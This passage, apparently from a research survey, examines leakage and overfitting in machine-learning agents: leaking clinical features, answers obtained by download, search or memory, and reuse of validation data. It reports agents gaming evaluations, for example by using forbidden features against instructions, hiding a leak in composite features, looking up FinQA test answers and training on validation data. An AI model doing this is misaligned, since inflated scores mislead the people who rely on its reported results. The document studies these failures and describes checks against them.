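An agent can choose leaking features without using a language model. Bao and colleagues ran forward selection, a decades-old routine that starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the validation score most, until no addition raises it. In the artificial data, it picked all three leaking features in all 10 runs, each with a different random seed. On average, it added the first of them at the second or third step. The routine doesn't use column names or any information about time, so it chose the leaking features entirely because of their effect on the score.

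Language models could do better because they can interpret feature names such as "length of stay". But all four small models run on the researchers' own computers used leaking features, both with a neutral prompt and with one that stressed accuracy. Larger commercial models explored the data with Python before submitting their choices, and Bao and colleagues varied their instructions. The basic version told the agent to maximize AUROC and did not mention a prediction time. The second told it to predict at admission and use no later information, and the third added a warning that a program would check for leakage. In the last version, the agent received the program's findings and could revise its submission. The table gives the number of runs with leaking features.

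| Model and month (2026) | No prediction time stated | Prediction time stated | Stated, with warning | Feedback from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
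| Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | not run |

The older models often used the leaking features despite an explicit instruction not to. The two newer models that ran under comparable conditions always followed the instruction, but without it they used the features in every run. Zero violations in ten runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 31%. The improvement also can't be credited to the models alone, because the providers' interfaces and some settings changed between August and September, and the full logs of the August runs no longer exist.

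In the initial batch of September runs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, nine of the 20 submissions were unreadable, so Bao and colleagues raised the number of steps from five to eight and treated the second batch as the main result. The readable submissions in the initial batch gave a similar result, as leaks appeared in all three runs without a stated prediction time and in none of the eight with one.

How much blame the agents deserve when nobody gave them a prediction time is debatable. A procedure on the fifth day is a legitimate input to a forecast made on the sixth, so an agent that uses it breaks only a rule it wasn't given. Length of stay, however, is known only when the patient's outcome is, so no forecast of death in hospital could use it. Bao and colleagues describe the runs without a prediction time as having a badly specified objective, and compare only the runs with an explicit instruction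 to gaming the rules. Requests to such agents should therefore state when the model will make its predictions. The agents on the financial forecasting platform likewise validated properly when the prompt told them how.

An agent can sometimes supply the missing rule itself, as Fable 5.1 did. It confirmed that the leaking features raised AUROC, then excluded them because they wouldn't be available at admission. However, the test had only three runs per condition, and the model worked in a chat setup with different tools. In an earlier test with another Claude model and a different version of the task, all four runs without a stated prediction time leaked. The two tests differed too much to show that the models improved.

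### Why AUROC moved less than AUPRC

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking features raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. The gains differ because deaths are rare, and AUROC measures false alarms as a share of survivors while AUPRC measures them as a share of all alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and the alarm threshold is set so that the model catches 100 of them. If a model without the leak flags 4% of the 9,800 survivors, it raises 392 false alarms, and its precision is 100/492, or 20%. If the leak cuts that rate to 0.5%, the model raises only 49 false alarms, and its precision is 100/149, or 67%.

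AUPRC averages precision over all possible shares of deaths caught, so a jump in precision from 20% to 67% over much of that range raises it substantially. AUROC is one minus the false-alarm rate averaged over the same range. In the example, that rate drops by 3.5 percentage points, so even if it dropped as much at every threshold, AUROC would rise by just 0.035. AUROC changes little because both models correctly rank thousands of survivors below the patients who died, and the improvement is confined to the few patients near the top of the list.

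An increase of 0.07 is comparatively small, but it is nearly three times the average inflation that Sharma measured for target encoding. Detecting it requires a clean pipeline for comparison, as does detecting an increase in AUPRC. Optimizing AUPRC instead doesn't keep leaking features out either. When Bao and colleagues repeated forward selection with AUPRC as the target, it again picked every leaking feature in all 10 runs, and the first one entered no later than before.

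AUPRC also depends on how common the outcome is. Random guessing scores about 0.02 when 2% of patients die and about 0.005 when 0.5% do, so AUPRC values can be compared only within one dataset. In the Chinese data, a small language model that wrote its own code had a reported AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking features.

### Checking provenance instead of names

A simple defence is to exclude features by name. *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (2021) describes a delirium model whose developers removed every clinical term containing "DELIR". This catches the obvious cases, but it misses a drug given for delirium and fails if someone renames a column.

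LeakBench instead checks provenance, the record of which source columns a feature comes from. An agent that creates a feature must declare its sources, and the checker looks up whether each was available by the prediction time. The feature fails if any source wasn't available or if the agent declares none, so an agent can't hide a leak by declaring nothing. A leak was hidden in an early manual run, when a Claude model folded a leaking column into new features that counted several things at once. To estimate the clean score, the suite then refits the same pipeline without the failed features.

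Bao and colleagues compared the two defences by renaming the columns in the artificial data. One version used meaningless names, from "f_01" to "f_07". The other gave the leaking columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. The list of forbidden names detected the leak in all 10 runs with the original names and in none of the 10 with either set of new names. The provenance check detected it in every run. It also detected a leaking column that the researchers had blended into a new feature called "composite_risk", which the list missed.

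The provenance check could hardly have failed this test, because its key to which columns are available tracked the renaming. In practice, somebody has to write that key. For the artificial data it is correct by construction, but for the real data Bao and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and no independent clinicians have validated them. They call this the main limitation of their work and are running a study in which experts will rate 22 submissions. The checker made no errors on 90 test submissions, but they measured this against their own labels too.

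The experts' opinion would be useful because even the "clean" scores could be too high on both datasets. In the Chinese data, the key treats diagnoses marked as present on admission as available at admission. If the hospitals assign those marks while coding after discharge, as US hospitals do, the clean model uses information that no doctor would have had in that form at admission. On MIMIC-IV, the key allows laboratory values from six hours before admission to 24 hours after it. If that window refers to when staff took the samples, some of the results would have arrived after the prediction.

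The check also relies on the agent's declarations. When the researchers submitted a leaking feature with a false declaration that named only legitimate sources, it passed. For agents that write code, the suite can extract the sources from the code that builds the features, which makes a false declaration harder. It still misses leaks created outside the declared pipeline, and it doesn't detect preprocessing mistakes such as scaling features using data from all patients. Detecting falsely declared sources would require tracing the data itself.

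A reliable key makes the repair easy. An ordinary program that deletes the flagged features and refits the model removed the leak in all ten runs, and the AUPRC fell from an apparent 0.466 to 0.277. Bao and colleagues also built a version in which a language model revises the submission, but conclude that this task doesn't need it. Errors in the key or the checker carry over to the repaired model. When the team made the checker miss each leaking feature with 20% probability, a leak survived in six of ten runs. With three leaking features, about half the runs would be expected to keep at least one (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

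### Can a language model judge availability?

Writing the key by hand is slow for a table with hundreds of columns, so it would help if a language model could infer from names and descriptions when each value becomes available. There is little evidence on whether one can. The best results come from the September runs with a stated prediction time, in which GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash avoided all the leaking columns in 20 of 20 runs. But the table had only seven columns, and the names of the three leaking ones hinted at the leak.

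Bao and colleagues had a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, read 22 submissions and judge whether each contained leakage. Its verdict matched the researchers' key for 19 of them (86%). That is too unreliable to replace the check, although the key could be wrong in some of the three disputed cases.

The same small model did better when the checker responded to a leaking submission by stating the availability rule, without naming any feature. It then removed all three leaking features in all three runs, whereas a request to try again or a bare warning never worked. In two of those runs, it also removed legitimate information. The average AUPRC was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the checker named the features to remove. A model judging availability can keep leaking features or remove legitimate information, and a count of remaining leaks detects only the first error.

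Column names seem to strongly affect whether the small model uses leaking features. With the original names and no stated prediction time, it avoided these features in two of five runs. With meaningless or disguised names, it used them in all five runs that produced a readable submission. There were very few runs, but an effect in this direction is plausible.

None of these tests covers columns that seem to be known at prediction time but aren't, such as a trial's enrolment, a diagnosis code or an average over "the past week". Experienced researchers made this mistake with diagnosis codes in 37 of 92 studies. A language model may have learned from the documentation that hospitals assign these codes at discharge, or from the 37 studies that using them is normal. The MIMIC table that an agent would load has columns for the patient, the admission, the code, its version and its position in the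 list. Without the accompanying page, an agent couldn't tell from this table that the codes date from the end of the stay.

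## Test answers reached through the internet or the model's memory

An agent with internet access can find information that wasn't in the files it received. If the hospital's X-rays come from a public collection, the agent can download the same images with their diagnoses. Even if the agent has no internet access, the test answers may have been in its language model's training data.

### The agent's score and the solution's score

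*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage in the evaluation of an agent from leakage inside the solution the agent writes. An evaluation leaks if the agent can get information about the task that it would lack on a new one, such as the winning entry in a past Kaggle competition. If the agent copies a sound entry, the resulting model predicts new cases as well as its score suggests, but the score exaggerates the agent's ability to solve a new problem.

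A clean evaluation can also expose a leak in the agent's solution, as in one of Jin's runs. An agent without web access or other people's solutions entered a competition on forecasting electricity use. It computed averages of past values up to two hours before each prediction, although in the competition those values arrive two days late. The average error was 29 on the agent's validation data. On the test data the recent values were missing, so the script replaced them with zeros, and the error rose to 234.

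Downloading the test labels inflates both scores. The table shows where to look for evidence of each route and whether the agent could recognize the problem.

| Route | Evidence | Could the agent know? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the test data | code, network log, downloaded files | yes, by searching the download for test records |
| Finding the answer or a winning solution by search | log of queries and visited pages | usually, because the page shows the same question or task |
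| Reusing notes or files from earlier tasks | file history | only if the notes name their sources |
| Downloading a model trained on the test data | the model's documentation, if complete | rarely |
| Relying on its own language model's memory | often nothing in the run | not reliably |

### Downloaded test data

*AIRA_2* (2026) presents a research agent that beat the best published result on 11 of 20 machine-learning tasks. The researchers then read all the solution code and found problems in five of the 11, all of them language or programming tasks. For FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, including the test answers, and looked up each test question in it. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. The system hid its own copy of the test labels from the agent, but that doesn't help if the same labels are public.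 The agent had the information to recognize the leak, because the lookup was visible in the code and the answers came from a file of test data.

A misleading file name makes the problem harder to recognize. On a task about what pronouns refer to, all three of the agent's record-beating runs trained on a public file called "validation", which the benchmark used as its test set. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve existing language models by further training, describes a similar case. All its agents showed they knew the rule against training on test data, yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding agent, often trained on a public "train" subset that held the evaluation data. In the ten-hour setting, this happened with three of the four models it was improving. The paper classes this as reward hacking, but it also describes the agent as failing to recognize what the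 subset contained, which sounds more like a mistake than a deliberate choice.

Downloaded models may also have been trained on test data. The *AIRA_2* agent used a public model for a set of programming problems that were probably in the model's training data. A network log shows which model an agent downloaded, but not what data the model was trained on.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) blocked web addresses that lead to the test labels or to models trained on them. Because a blocklist can miss some addresses, it also had a language model read the data, reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs to judge whether the agent had obtained the labels or such a model.

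### Answers found by search

An agent looking for background information can find the test question and its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical questions, which many websites reproduce. They mostly used Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent whose searches and page visits are fully visible. A language model judged whether each retrieved page gave the answer. On one dataset with human labels, it found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

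On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian exam questions, the agent retrieved the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. Its accuracy was 72% without web search and 87% with it. Leaving out the 507 questions lowers the accuracy with search to about 85%. Much of the gain from search could have come from legitimate pages, and if the 507 questions were about as hard as the rest, leaked answers explain only a small part of it.

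The study's largest estimate of score inflation is 4 percentage points, on 149 questions from the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious web address. However, the detector found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, and those three can account for at most 2 of the 4 points.

An agent can often see test answers online without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US exam questions. It answered 97% correctly without search, so search could add at most three percentage points, and it scored 99% with search. Commercial agents like this one show only a summary and the addresses they visited, so outsiders can't check what they searched for or took from each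 page.

In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rank laboratory experiments by their outcomes. The 100 public tasks came from published papers, which the agents were not allowed to use. The agents had to stop if they came across the results, and disclose any results they recalled. Agents disclosed a recollection in 42% of the reports. A program also flagged 110 of 1,300 runs because a tool had returned an identifier of the source paper.

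The flagged runs did little better than the others, if at all. They beat the threshold for chance 41% of the time, compared with 42% for unflagged runs on the same tasks. After adjusting for the task and the agent, Tu and colleagues found that flagged runs had an advantage of 0.053 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the evidence was weak. An identifier in the log doesn't show that the agent read the results. The log is also incomplete, because almost a quarter of the runs made network requests outside the monitored tools, mostly to download software.

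### Searching the web as of an earlier date

Researchers often test forecasting agents with questions about past events, using a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked about 390 such questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Despite the filter, searches returned at least one page that directly revealed the outcome for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

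The filter fails partly because pages change after they are published. A list of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Some pages also have the wrong date. An omission can also reveal the outcome. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran might run to 2025 without mentioning a war.

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the model scored 0.244 without documents, 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with documents that strongly leaked the outcome. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the outcome,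 so the average effect over a whole benchmark would be smaller.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a language model to flag search results that contained later knowledge, and found that removing the flagged questions changed the Brier score by less than 1%. But in a manual check of 502 search records, the language model had caught 16 leaks and missed nine, so the small change shows only that the leaks it caught had little effect.

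*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of questions can also leak the outcome. If somebody writes questions from later news reports, a question about an obscure minister's resignation may exist only because the minister resigned. An agent that can identify the questions as being about past events can exploit this without opening a web page, so the network log would contain no trace of it.

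### Notes and files from earlier tasks

Some agents keep notes on finished tasks and use them on later ones. Jin and colleagues don't consider this leakage in itself, because people also learn from experience. It becomes leakage if the notes contain the solution to the task being tested, or come from a later task that built on the tested one. For example, a gold-medal entry in the second of two competitions for AI systems that solve olympiad mathematics reused code from the winner of the first. Excluding only the notes on the first competition would therefore leave part of its solution in the notes on the second. Such concerns are one reason the leaderboard of *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of 75 Kaggle competitions, has paused new submissions.

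To prevent this, Jin and colleagues took notes only from 148 competitions that the 12 test competitions could not have influenced. These notes still raised the agent's average score from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large gain from notes is not evidence of leakage. An auditor has to trace each note to its source, which is possible here because every note had to cite the passages it was based on.

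Leftover files need the same kind of record, because a saved table of X-ray features may not show whether somebody computed them using the test diagnoses.

### Forecasts by a model that knows the outcome

When a language model forecasts an event from before its training cutoff, its training data may include the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This instruction closed 48% of the performance gap between events before and after the models' cutoffs. On the same questions about late 2024, a DeepSeek model trained on data from after the events had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, with an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. DeepSeek was slightly worse on events after both models' cutoffs. Over 98% of the models' written explanations contained no facts from after the date limit they were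 given, so neither an agent's explanation nor its statement that it will ignore the outcome is reliable evidence that it did.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a forecast. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture, P = (1 − w)H + wY, in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). H is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome, and w is how far memory moves the forecast towards the outcome. The leak reduces the squared error from (H − Y)² to (1 − w)²(H − Y)². For example, if the honest forecast is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

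Researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from the articles for one copy. A single article with the outcome improved the Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. For questions without such articles, the two copies scored about the same.

Results from finance are mixed. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and used them to judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. Trading on these judgements gave a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20 when each model judged only headlines from after its cutoff, and 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all the headlines.

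But later training data can also make forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast stock returns from past returns alone. Among models trained on US data, those whose training data ran past the forecast date had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons for the US market. Patterns from later years may fit earlier markets badly, and a table of returns is harder to memorize than the fact that a company went bankrupt. A model trained on later data breaks the rule that forecasters can use only information available at the forecast date, but whether this inflated its score still has to be measured.

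### Tests for memorized data

The most direct test searches the model's training data for the test records. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) did this for 83 software benchmarks and StarCoder, a model with public training data. On average, 4.8% of the records in Python benchmarks had leaked, but in QuixBugs, a small benchmark, all of them had. On a set of programming problems, the model's success rate was 4.9 times higher for leaked problems than for the rest. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test their models' behaviour instead.

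One such test gives the model the start of a record and checks whether it can complete the rest. An exact completion is strong evidence of memorization if the record is long and irregular, but weak evidence if the record is predictable enough to guess. Failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the answer, because it can retain an answer without being able to recite the record.

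Another test changes the wording but not the content. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) renames the functions and variables in a piece of code and replaces its test cases. It flags the original as memorized if the model predicts it better than every altered version. On two models trained for one pass through the leaked code, the method reached F1 scores of 70 and 75 out of 100. When it had access only to a model's output, as with most commercial systems, it scored 53 on one of the two. These scores may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers first removed all samples that it would have flagged even before this training.

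A tester can also check for memorized answers by making a task unreadable. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) garbled programming and mathematics problems until people could no longer understand them. Language models still solved some of them, but not garbled problems published after the models' training cutoffs, which suggests that the models had recognized the older ones.

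*MLE-bench* rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where they came from. An agent based on GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of runs with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. This is evidence that the descriptions weren't simply triggering recall, but a model might also recognize a competition from its column names. Models newer than GPT-4o may also remember more.

Comparing code is a weaker check still. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared an agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions and found them less similar to those solutions than the solutions were to one another. Nam and colleagues had a language model compare their agent's solutions with popular Kaggle posts, and it judged all of them sufficiently new. Neither check rules out that an agent remembered the winning idea, such as which type of model won, and wrote new code for it.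 Remembering that can save days of experiments without producing any matching lines of code.

Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is also unreliable, because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier events. General knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so they looked for a sudden drop in performance there. They found a drop of 0.078, measured by Brier score, for GPT-5.5 but no significant drop for three other models. The smallest effect their method could reliably detect ranged from 0.05 to 0.11, so it might have missed a leak as large as the one they created with 64 articles.

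New data are the best protection. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) restricts agents to an archive of pages published before the forecast date, and requires that date to fall after the models' cutoffs. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that code is new, because programmers often copy from older projects. Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory experiments. Twelve of the 13 agent configurations ranked the outcomes better than chance, which neither search nor memorized results can explain. But 16 tasks were too few to show which configuration was best.

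## What happens when an agent reuses its validation data

Validation data become less reliable each time an agent uses them, even if they are new and correctly split. An agent that scores many models on the same validation data and keeps the best will usually report too high a score, because the top-scoring model tends to have been lucky as well as good. This can happen without faulty code, related records or outside information.

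### The best of many equally good models

Suppose a model classifies 80% of new X-rays correctly and the agent tests it on 1,000 validation images. The score will rarely be exactly 80%, because some samples contain more difficult images than others. The standard error, which is the typical difference between the score and the true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of images. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

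Suppose the agent builds many models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the highest score. If the scores' deviations from 80% are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will exceed 80% on average by the standard error multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of models.

| Models tried | Factor | Excess with 1,000 images | Excess with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
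| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

Every pipeline here is sound and each score on its own is unbiased, so the excess comes entirely from picking the highest score. Picking from ten models already produces almost half the excess of picking from a thousand.

In practice the excess is often smaller. Models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so their scores rise and fall together. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Real models also differ in quality, and a model that is far better than the rest will score highest without luck.

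An agent can roughly estimate this inflation from the number of models it scored and the number of cases it used. The estimate also depends on how correlated the models' scores are, which is usually unknown, so testing the winning model once on untouched data is more reliable than calculating a correction.

### When each experiment depends on the last score

The agent in the table could have written all its models before seeing any score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from a standard guarantee for models fixed in advance. The probability that any of k models has a score more than ε away from its true value is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With n = 1,000 cases, a single model's score is within 4.3 points of the truth with 95% probability, and the scores of 1,000 models are all within 7.3 points with the same probability.

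The guarantee doesn't cover adaptive reuse, in which the agent uses earlier scores to design each experiment. Those scores contain information about the validation answers, so the next model depends on the data used to evaluate it. The formula assumes that the model doesn't depend on that data.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much reusing validation data can inflate a score. The attacker ignores the task and submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, each of which is right about half the time. The attacker then discards the lists that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the rest for each case. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With 1,000 lists and 1,000 cases, the best single list should score about 55% on those cases, and the vote should score about 71%. The vote should still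 score only 50% on any other cases.

The excess from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions, while the excess from picking the best of k fixed models grows only with √(log k/n). An agent trying to improve a model has no reason to search like this attacker, but the usual loop doesn't guarantee that the agent's excess will stay near the lower rate.

### Counting what the agent could have learned

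A guarantee is still possible if only a little information about the validation answers can reach the final model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply this idea to research agents. Suppose that the final model depends on the validation data only through a message, and that the message comes from a list of M possibilities fixed in advance. Then at most M different models can result, however cleverly the agent picks the message, and the calculation for fixed models applies to all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the validation error and the true error is at most

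√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

An agent that makes 30 runs with 1,000 validation cases, and learns only whether each run beat the best so far, can receive at most 2³⁰ different sequences of answers, about a billion. With δ at 5%, the bound is 11 points. If the agent sees the exact accuracy instead, each run has 1,001 possible results, and the bound rises to 32 points, which is too loose to be useful. With 10,000 cases, the bound for yes-or-no answers falls to 3.5 points.

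These figures are worst-case limits, and the actual gap is usually much smaller. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) lists two alternatives to restricting information: correcting the statistics for how the analysis was chosen, and using separate data for choosing the analysis and for estimating.

### The ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt designed the ladder for competition leaderboards. It releases a new score only when a model is clearly better than the best one so far. It uses the error rate, so lower is better, and a margin η set in advance:

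1. Set the best error to infinity.
2. Receive a model and compute its error on the hidden data.
3. If the error is below the best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and make it the new best.
4. Otherwise, leave the best unchanged.
5. Announce the best and return to step 2.

A participant whose model is slightly better or worse sees the same score as before, so they can't exploit small fluctuations. With a margin of one percentage point, the announced best error can improve only about 100 times, even if the participant submits a million models. This keeps the number of possible sequences of announced scores small. The announced best error differs from the lowest true error so far by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this bound to the order of 1/n^0.4 with a randomized version.

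In a second version of the ladder, the margin is set automatically to one standard error of the difference between the new model's score and the best score so far. Suppose the two models disagree on 60 of 1,000 images, with exactly one of them right on each. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.8 percentage points, so the new model has to get at least eight more images right than the previous best.

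This strictness hardly changed the ranking when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Much of the original ranking was uncertain anyway, since only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the top one on separate data.

The ladder gives weaker protection if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same concern applies to an agent that runs several copies in parallel, each with its own ladder, and pools what they learn.

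Blum and Hardt suggest that the ladder may also explain why repeated testing often does little harm. Analysts who use the held-out data only to check whether a model is well above the previous best are following the ladder without knowing it. Many research agents use a similar keep-or-discard rule, but theirs keeps a change even if it improves the score by only one case. The agent also sees and records the exact score of each discarded change, which the ladder would withhold.

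The version that Bertran and colleagues built for agents has no margin and never reveals a number:

1. Before the search, fix the maximum number of models, T, and the maximum number of improvements, K.
2. Receive a model from the agent and compute its validation error.
3. If the error is below the best so far, store the model as the new best and answer "improved". Otherwise answer "not improved".
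4. Stop after T models or K improvements, and return the stored model.

The first model always counts as an improvement, so the model stored at the j-th improvement depends only on when improvements 2 through j occurred. This leaves at most "T − 1 choose j − 1" possibilities, where T is the number of models. With 50 models, K = 7 improvements and 5,000 validation cases, the first stored model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value. The seventh stored model has about 14 million possibilities, so its limit widens to 4.7 points. These limits hold for all seven at once with 95% probability, but only if nobody adjusts T or K after seeing the results.

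### Agents with one-bit feedback and 32-token prompts

Bertran and colleagues tested how much validation information agents need. They ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets, including census records, photographs and text for training language models. The agents could submit models for scoring but couldn't open the validation data. The researchers measured clean performance on a separate holdout set that the agents never saw.

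When the agents received numerical scores, validation and holdout performance stayed close together on all eight datasets, even though some searches ran to several hundred iterations. When one-bit answers replaced the scores, the agents' holdout results were as good or slightly better on every dataset, with three runs per condition. The useful changes apparently had effects large enough for an agent to find them without exact numbers. On the five classification tasks, a tighter form of the bound put the true accuracy within 0.6 to 2.5 points of the validation accuracy, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

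The next experiment limited the information passed on from the search. A second agent read the log and compressed the strategy behind each new best model into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this prompt and the training data, without the original code or any validation feedback. In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model's validation result was at most 5% worse than the original's.

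The prompts mostly listed familiar choices such as the type of network, the learning rate and the batch size. They carried information, because fresh agents given an empty prompt only matched the first model of each search. In one language-modelling search, performance held up with a 16-token prompt but collapsed with an eight-token one, which was too short to include the batch size and other settings.

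A 32-token strategy can hold little information about the quirks of individual validation records. But the experiment can't rule out small inflation, because a tolerance of 5% allows a model with 94% accuracy to lose almost five points. That is more than the excess expected from choosing the best of 1,000 equally accurate models on 1,000 images. The formal bound is also loose for these prompts, allowing a gap of about 20 points with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases.

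The direct comparison with the holdout data is therefore the better evidence that these agents overfitted little. A study of over 100 Kaggle competitions, cited by Bertran and colleagues, also found little overfitting. But most of their own classification datasets had at least 20,000 validation cases, and none had fewer than 5,000. In a medical study with 200 validation patients, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the best of 100 equally accurate, independent models would score about seven points above its true accuracy.

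### Agents that could open the validation data

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues put the validation records and their labels in the agents' workspace and told the agents to maximize validation performance by any means. For some tasks, they also made memorizing easier by adding wrong labels or shrinking the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200.

Of the 102 models that set a new best score, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than their holdout result. The agents had trained on the validation data, for example by mixing it into the training set or by fine-tuning on it at the end. This direct contamination is far cruder than adaptive reuse, where an agent fits its choices to a series of scores, so the 38 cases don't show how often adaptive reuse inflates a score. The access, the prompt and some of the datasets changed together, so the cases also don't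 show which change mattered most.

The experiment tested whether rebuilding a model can expose such exploitation. A fresh agent rebuilt each model from a prompt of up to 128 tokens, without any validation data. The test flagged the original model if its validation result was more than 5% better than the rebuilt model's. It flagged all 38 exploiting models (100% sensitivity) and six of the other 64 (91% specificity).

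This check appeals to auditors because it needs no new data, only another agent and another training run. However, its perfect sensitivity was measured only on gaps above 10%, and the experiment counted anything smaller as honest. The check also misses any leak that fits into a short prompt. For example, a fresh agent that followed the advice "Include length of stay" would reproduce the inflated score in full. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that had memorized the validation records during training could also carry information about them outside the prompt.

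### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

Studies of agents on *MLE-bench*, the collection of Kaggle competitions, had seemed to show more serious overfitting. In one, choosing each agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Longer searches could also make the final entry worse. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause with the Meta agent that had looked up test answers in the FinQA dataset.

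They took evaluation out of the agent's hands. Before the search, a program randomly divides each competition's labelled data into three parts and uses the same division for every candidate:

| Share of data | Use | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | training | records and labels |
| 10% | guiding the search | scores only |
| 10% | choosing the final entry | nothing |

The system measures the final result on the competition's own test data, which remain separate. When the agent submits a solution, the system runs it in a separate container and computes the score there.

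External scoring prevents mistakes that can misdirect a whole search. In one example, an agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its script stored the correct outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned a perfect error of 0.0 for any predictions. If the search had used this score, no later model could have beaten an unremarkable one.

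Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the full system with a version in which the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank over 30 competitions, where 100 means first place on the human leaderboard.

| Search time | Hidden evaluation | Agents' own evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
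| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The agents kept improving with hidden evaluation but made no progress after the first day with their own. The difference is 15 points at 24 hours and almost 20 at 72, although the figures given in the paper's text are 13.0 and 18.4. Each average has a standard error of about four points, so hidden evaluation has a clear advantage, but its exact size is uncertain.

This comparison alone can't separate overfitting from noise, so the researchers also chose the final entries once with the data that had guided the search and once with the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, choosing by those data should have given worse entries as the search went on. Instead, test results kept improving and were almost the same with both methods. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, but that true overfitting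 may still appear when agents have more computing power.

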